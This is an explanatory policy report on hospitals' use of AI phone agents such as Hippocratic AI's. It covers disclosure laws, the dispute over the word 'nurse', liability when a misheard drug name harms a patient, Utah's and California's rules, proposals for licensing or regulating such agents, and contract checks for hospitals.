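| Question | California | A state with no AI disclosure or title law |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agent say that it is AI? | Yes, aloud, at the start and the end | No specific duty, though lying about it could be unlawful deception |
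| May it call itself a nurse? | No | Depends on licensing laws written for people |
| Must she have agreed to the call? | Yes, beforehand, but not in writing | The same, because the rule is federal |
| Can she reach a human? | The hospital must tell her how | Depends on the hospital's own policy |

Even California's law gives patients only a limited right to reach a human. AB 3030 requires clear instructions for contacting a health care provider, an employee or another "appropriate person", but it sets no deadline and does not require a live transfer. Giving a patient a daytime number at 8 p.m. might therefore be enough. Escalation does not solve this, because it depends on the agent detecting a reason to hand over the call, and a patient may simply want to talk to a nurse. The hospital should have the agent transfer anyone who asks, or arrange a prompt callback if no nurse is free.

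A patient who hangs up halfway through the call never hears the closing notice, so the opening one matters most. A hospital could check recordings of live calls to see whether the agent says it is AI before it confirms who has answered, and whether it uses words an elderly patient would understand. The term "virtual care assistant" may be unclear, because it could also describe a person working from home.

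A hospital group also cannot use the California script everywhere, because Texas requires written notice and Utah's protection from penalties requires disclosure throughout the conversation, not just at the start and end. Even proper notice does not expand what the agent may do. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces a California law, signed in September, that bars health facilities from using AI to perform licensed clinical functions independently.

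### The dispute over the word "nurse"

Hippocratic AI at first promoted its agents at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a registered nurse. *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back*, a March 2025 Associated Press report on Euronews, says the company had since dropped that language and was instead assuring customers that it had tested the AI carefully. The company's page for Polaris 5.0 still lists the $9 price.

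The company now avoids nursing terms. In August, Hippocratic AI (2026) announced a new generation of products called "orchestrators", to follow its "agents". Shah was right to refuse to call an agent a nurse in his November 2026 interview with NEJM AI, but he had little to lose by then, because Washington had banned the title for AI and California had banned false claims to a licence.

National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, objects to more than the title, and has helped organise over 20 demonstrations demanding a say in how hospitals use AI and protection for nurses who disregard automated advice. Michelle Mahon of the union told the Associated Press that hospitals had been waiting for something with "enough legitimacy to replace nurses". Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, said in a National Nurses United release that nurses do not oppose technology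 that supplements their work but believe employers want AI to cut labour costs.

Hippocratic AI did not grant the Associated Press an interview. The closest it has come to responding is assuring hospitals that the care team still makes the final decisions. The company can also point to its calls to Spanish-speaking families in Cincinnati, where the agent did little work that staff would otherwise have done.

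Both accounts can be true, depending on the hospital. An agent adds to nurses' work when it makes calls no one was making, but replaces some of their hours when it takes over calls they used to make. The old advertisement supports the union's suspicion, because comparing the price with a nurse's wage matters most to a buyer who expects to pay for fewer nurses. Unions also have jobs to protect, and SEIU California, another union with nurse members, co-sponsored AB 489 with the state's medical association, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). Patients still have their own interest in knowing whether they are talking to a nurse.

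### Whether disclosure helps patients

A patient who knows the caller is an AI can decide what to tell it, ask for a person or hang up. Monique Hernandez, a nurse and union officer, said in support of AB 489 that misleading patients "undermines the trust we work tirelessly to build at the bedside" (Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta, 2025).

There is also a safety argument for disclosure. A patient who mentions a swollen leg to an agent she thinks is a nurse may assume that a professional has judged it harmless. If the agent missed the symptom's importance, she may not tell anyone else. She might have phoned her doctor as well if she had known she was talking to software. Disclosure is therefore most useful on calls where the agent fails, and it is more necessary when the agent's voice is designed to sound attentive.

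Disclosure could also discourage people from responding to useful calls. If a notice put off one in ten of those who would otherwise respond, a campaign like the one for overdue lung scans, which brought back 249 people, would bring back about 25 fewer. One of the 249 had cancer, so the hospital would miss roughly one cancer in every ten such campaigns. The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, and one case is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Any patients lost this way would be people who had already ignored letters and texts.

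A notice can also meet the legal requirement without informing the patient. A link included in a stack of admission forms may satisfy Texas law, yet the patient may still not know that the caller is an AI when the phone rings. California's spoken notice is harder to miss, but patients can easily forget a hurried sentence at the start of an unexpected call.

A hospital could measure these effects by randomly assigning patients to hear different lawful opening statements. It would count how many patients hang up and how many symptoms the rest report, then ask the rest a day later whether they had spoken to a person or a machine. If many said a nurse had called, the notice would have failed to inform them, even though it complied with the law.

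If many patients hung up when told that the caller was AI, that would not be a good reason to make the notice vaguer, because it would mean that some patients stay on the line only when they don't realise this. Those who hung up would still need the check, and the hospital would have to find a nurse to call them. This will be hardest for hospitals that bought the agent because they had no nurse to spare.

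## Deciding who is responsible when a call harms a patient

Suppose the agent reaches the California woman with the new blood thinner and asks what else she takes. She says Aleve, a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding, but the speech recogniser transcribes this as Allegra, an allergy pill. She mentions that her stomach has been sore and asks whether the two medicines are safe together. The agent tells her they are and ends the call without escalating. Four days later she is in the emergency department with a bleeding ulcer.

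If the hospital kept the recording, the error is easy to prove, because the audio differs from the transcript. Deciding who should pay is harder. The woman could sue the hospital, a clinician, Hippocratic AI or all of them. Most of her claims would be for negligence, so she would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

### The hospital

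A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, but software is not an employee, and an LLM agent is not automatically an "agent" in the legal sense. The patient's lawyer would therefore probably argue that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the product. Many state courts already accept similar claims about staff and equipment. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the supreme court of Pennsylvania, where WellSpan is based, held that hospitals must maintain adequate equipment, select competent doctors, oversee patient care and enforce adequate policies.

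She would then have to show what a reasonable hospital would have done differently, and there is little to compare the hospital's conduct with. Slides on clinical AI from the State of Utah describe supervision, liability and any AI standard of care as unsettled. A hospital that relied only on the company's test results would be in a weaker position than one that had listened to a sample of its own calls.

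The hospital's best defence may be causation. Many of these calls go to patients who would otherwise get no call, so the hospital could argue that without the agent she would have gone on taking Aleve. That argument would be strong if the agent had only failed to ask about painkillers, but it is much weaker here because she asked a direct question and relied on the answer. She might otherwise have asked a pharmacist. Courts have long held that people who volunteer help must take reasonable care when others rely on it.

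### The clinician

A malpractice claim requires a professional who was responsible for the patient's care and fell below the standard of a reasonable colleague. No clinician heard this call. The most likely defendants are the doctor who approved a protocol that did not require the agent to confirm drug names, and a nurse who read the summary afterwards. The summary would have listed Allegra, so the nurse could not have caught the mistake from the drug name, but a sore stomach in someone on a blood thinner might have been enough reason to phone the patient.

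The nurse would be in more trouble if the agent had flagged the sore stomach and she had dismissed it. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors are more likely to lose malpractice suits. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The participants only read a short case, whereas a real jury hears experts and deliberates. Even so, a nurse's defence may depend on the agent's false-alarm rate, which Hippocratic AI has not published.

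In November the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a product that then causes harm. It would also require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits.

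Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA's liability framework gives doctors, developers and deployers separate duties. The framework also opposes vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The AMA is right that a doctor can't be responsible for a call she never heard. But protecting doctors from liability would leave injured patients worse off wherever developers can also escape it.

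### The developer

To win a negligence claim against Hippocratic AI, the woman would have to show that the company took too little care in designing, testing or warning about the agent. The company would struggle to argue that a misheard drug name was unforeseeable. It has published a 7.3% error rate for recognising medical speech, and Becker's Healthcare and Hippocratic AI list inconsistent pronunciation of drug names among the problems found in live calls. The company would reply that it built a feature to address each problem and that mishearings are now rare. Her lawyer would ask why the agent did not read back the drug's name with its purpose, such as "Allegra, for allergies?", to check that it had heard correctly.

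A product liability claim does not always require proof of carelessness. The patient would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. In many states she would also have to show that a safer design was feasible, and she could again use reading the name back as her example.

Product liability claims face an obstacle because courts disagree on whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, defines products mainly as tangible goods. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for scoring the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.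 Confusing two drug names looks like a design fault, but Hippocratic AI could argue that it sells a service, and its hourly pricing supports that argument.

A licence agreement may also protect the developer. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool, in which the developer escaped liability because its agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Hippocratic AI similarly assures hospitals that their care teams make the final decisions. However, the Alabama reasoning fits the woman's case badly, because no doctor made a decision after the agent answered her and before she took her next Aleve. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

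Contracts matter more between the hospital and the developer. An indemnity clause obliges one of them to cover the other's losses, and a liability cap limits how much it has to pay. Neither clause normally binds the patient, who signed nothing with the developer. She can sue both, and they can dispute their shares of the damages later.

### How the lack of FDA review affects these claims

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims against manufacturers over devices that passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had largely denied that protection to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which UpDoc took. Hippocratic AI therefore gives up little protection from such claims by not having 510(k) clearance.

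The woman could not sue merely because the agent lacked clearance, since only the government enforces the device law. In some states she could argue that selling an uncleared device is evidence of negligence. The court would then have to decide whether checking her medicines was a device function, which is uncertain. The company would argue that skipping a review the law does not require cannot be negligent.

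The practical effects are probably larger. Without device reports, her lawyer has no public record of earlier mishearings to show that the company knew about the problem. A hospital that buys an unreviewed product cannot say it relied on the FDA's judgment, so its own checks become the main evidence that it chose carefully.

### Lawsuits so far

One news search and one web search found no lawsuit accusing Hippocratic AI of harming a patient. They did find a trademark suit that a plaintiff called Hippocratic AI, Inc. filed in September 2023 against Munjal Shah and a company named Health GPT, Inc.; the case closed that November (PacerMonitor, 2023). The absence of injury suits is mildly reassuring at best, because a patient who bleeds four days after a call may never connect the two, and many disputes settle before anyone files a claim.

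The closest cases involve ChatGPT. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They argue that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. A Florida man made the same accusation in an earlier suit, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. If courts accept that theory, it could also apply to a phone agent that answers a question about drug interactions. Hippocratic AI's patients have more reason to trust the agent, though, because it calls them on behalf of their own hospital, whereas these users turned to a general chatbot on their own.

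Hospitals can also face claims when nobody has been hurt. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a suit over two California health systems' use of Abridge, an AI tool that records and transcribes medical visits. The patients say they received no clear notice and are suing under wiretapping and medical privacy laws. A phone agent also records and processes what patients say, so a hospital should get patients' consent to being recorded as well as to the call.

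### Utah's draft and the Doctronic pilot

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and governors had signed 33 of them in 22 states by the end of July, according to Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. Utah is working on some of the most detailed rules. On November 24 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published draft language for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic sets out its three classes of clinical AI:

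- An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to.
- A directive system follows an approved protocol and can take clinical action before any provider has checked it.
- An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe with no "meaningful review" by a clinician.

To meet that standard, a licensed provider must judge the output for the particular patient before the patient receives it, and must be free to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count. The draft also rules out confirming only that the system ran and letting outputs go ahead unless a clinician stops them. Nor can a clinician be given too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge them.

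No telephone agent can meet this standard during a call, because each reply reaches the patient immediately. If telling the woman that her medicines were safe together counts as a clinical action, the agent was probably a directive system. Hippocratic AI could then run it in Utah only under a temporary agreement with the state, and that agreement could not waive malpractice liability. The company would be liable as if it were a health care provider. The hospital might also be liable, because the draft covers anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system. The woman could recover the full amount from either.

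The draft is more lenient toward clinicians. If a clinician acts on a wrong output that showed no reasonably detectable sign of error, the law would presume that he or she met the standard of care. That presumption would not protect a hospital accused of selecting or monitoring the system badly.

Utah already has one such agreement, with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for $4. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system can renew prescriptions by itself and reviewers check about 10% of them. Checking 10% would not count as meaningful review under the new draft. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* adds that Doctronic must report to the state monthly and share performance benchmarks with the medical board.

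In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the pilot pending further discussion. It argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment, since a drug that was safe last year may not be safe now. Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, but the argument is sound. It also applies to the woman's call, because what she took alongside the same prescription had changed. Tanner reported in November that a licensed practitioner still authorised every Doctronic request, so the pilot has not yet shown how the system performs alone. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that Utah has nevertheless approved three more pilots that could lead to care plans and medication without human review.

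### California's SB 903 and federal law

California's SB 903 would restrict the use of AI in psychotherapy. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), the bill would let an AI score a standard mental health questionnaire but not interpret the score. The AI also could not triage patients or detect their emotions or mental states without a licensed professional's review and approval. The bill probably does not cover discharge calls, but it is more likely to cover an agent that screens callers for depression. Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto the bill. The search did not establish what he did, so a hospital should check the bill's status before relying on it.

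Federal action has not displaced these state rules. The health economist Alon Bergman told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, that an executive order cannot override state law by itself because that power belongs to Congress. The White House can still put pressure on state legislatures. A Utah bill on the most powerful AI models failed in the state Senate in 2026 after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

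Two other federal measures would make a hospital's checks more important. From December 28, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built or how it performs. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare test payment for AI that performs clinical functions on its own. As described in Nonalgorithmic, neither measure would replace state malpractice law.

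### Licences, products or a federal office

Some researchers want to license clinical AI much as states license doctors. Under a proposal by Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel in *JAMA* in April 2026, an AI would have to match or beat the median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then work under supervision, like a resident, before receiving a time-limited licence for a defined set of tasks. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model law for states, would similarly recognise autonomous AI as a type of health care provider.

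A licence is meant for a fairly stable practitioner, but developers replace their models every few months. Exams are also a poor test for the mistakes agents make on calls. An agent could pass all three exams and still hear "Allegra" when a patient says "Aleve". Eric Bressman supports licensing but concedes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that board-style exams are no longer a meaningful benchmark. The supervised period would be more useful if developers had to repeat it after major updates.

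Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, would regulate agents as products. In the principles that Nonalgorithmic summarises, he points out that an agent is sold for profit and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. He wants independent checks of promotional claims and clear conditions of use, including which patients the agent serves and how it works with their clinicians. This approach suits Hippocratic AI's agents because a single fault in the speech recogniser can recur across thousands of calls. But product regulation works best when the product has a narrow purpose. Bressman argues that the FDA's framework was never designed for one model that interprets lab results, doses drugs and counsels patients, and the FDA does not review an agent that falls outside the definition of a device.

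A third proposal, which Bergman combines with licensing, is an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Congress would have to create the office, and developers' fees would fund it. Its certificates would bind the states, so companies would not face 50 sets of rules. But a weak federal standard would also apply everywhere, and states could no longer refuse a product they considered unsafe.

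Product rules seem to fit a hospital's phone agents best, along with a duty on each hospital to test the agents locally. The AMA's separate framework for agentic AI, described in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), is compatible with this approach. It would require evidence before an agent performs clinical functions, and it includes questions about which tasks the agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable.

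### Checks before signing

A hospital signing a contract now cannot wait for any of these schemes. Advocate Health, a large non-profit system based in North Carolina, offers a partial example. It evaluates every AI product under its Fair AI Governance Framework before deployment. Becker's Healthcare and Hippocratic AI report that clinicians and nurses designed and tested each agent, including its escalation protocols, and that agents connected callers to the suicide and crisis line in under 30 seconds in testing. The account comes from the seller and a customer, and it omits the number of test calls and any connection times from live use. Another hospital can copy the process but needs test results of its own.

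| Check | What the hospital should get in writing | Effect on the Aleve call |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of permitted tasks and questions the agent must transfer | A question about drug interactions goes to a nurse or pharmacist |
| Local test data | Error rates for its own patients, by language and age | Reveals how often the agent mishears drug names |
| Escalation times | Live waits for a human, including nights and weekends | She reaches someone before she hangs up |
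| Incident reporting | A deadline for reporting errors, including those at other hospitals | The hospital hears about earlier mix-ups |
| Audit rights | Access to recordings, logs and notice of model changes | Reviewers can compare the audio with the transcript |
| Indemnity | Who pays for which errors, up to what amount, backed by what insurance | Her compensation does not fall on the hospital by default |

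Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital prediction tool whose good results in the vendor's reports did not guarantee good results elsewhere. The sample of calls has to be large enough to find rare errors. If the agent mishears a medication or symptom on one call in 500, as Hippocratic AI's latest figures suggest, reviewers need about 1,500 calls for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. They also have to listen to the recordings, because if the agent mishears another drug's name as Allegra, the transcript will still look normal.

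The hospital can borrow from Utah's procedure for companies that want an agreement with the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires a working version that officials can try to break, a list of the company's own test cases for generative AI, and a copy of its insurance policy. A hospital's nurses could spend an afternoon testing whether the agent understands mumbled drug names over a bad phone line.

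The indemnity needs particular attention because the agents are cheap. A hospital that makes 50,000 ten-minute calls a year at $9 an hour would pay about $75,000. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees, and a claim for one patient's serious bleed could exceed that. The hospital should ask for a much higher cap on injury claims and for proof that the vendor's insurance covers advice given by an AI.
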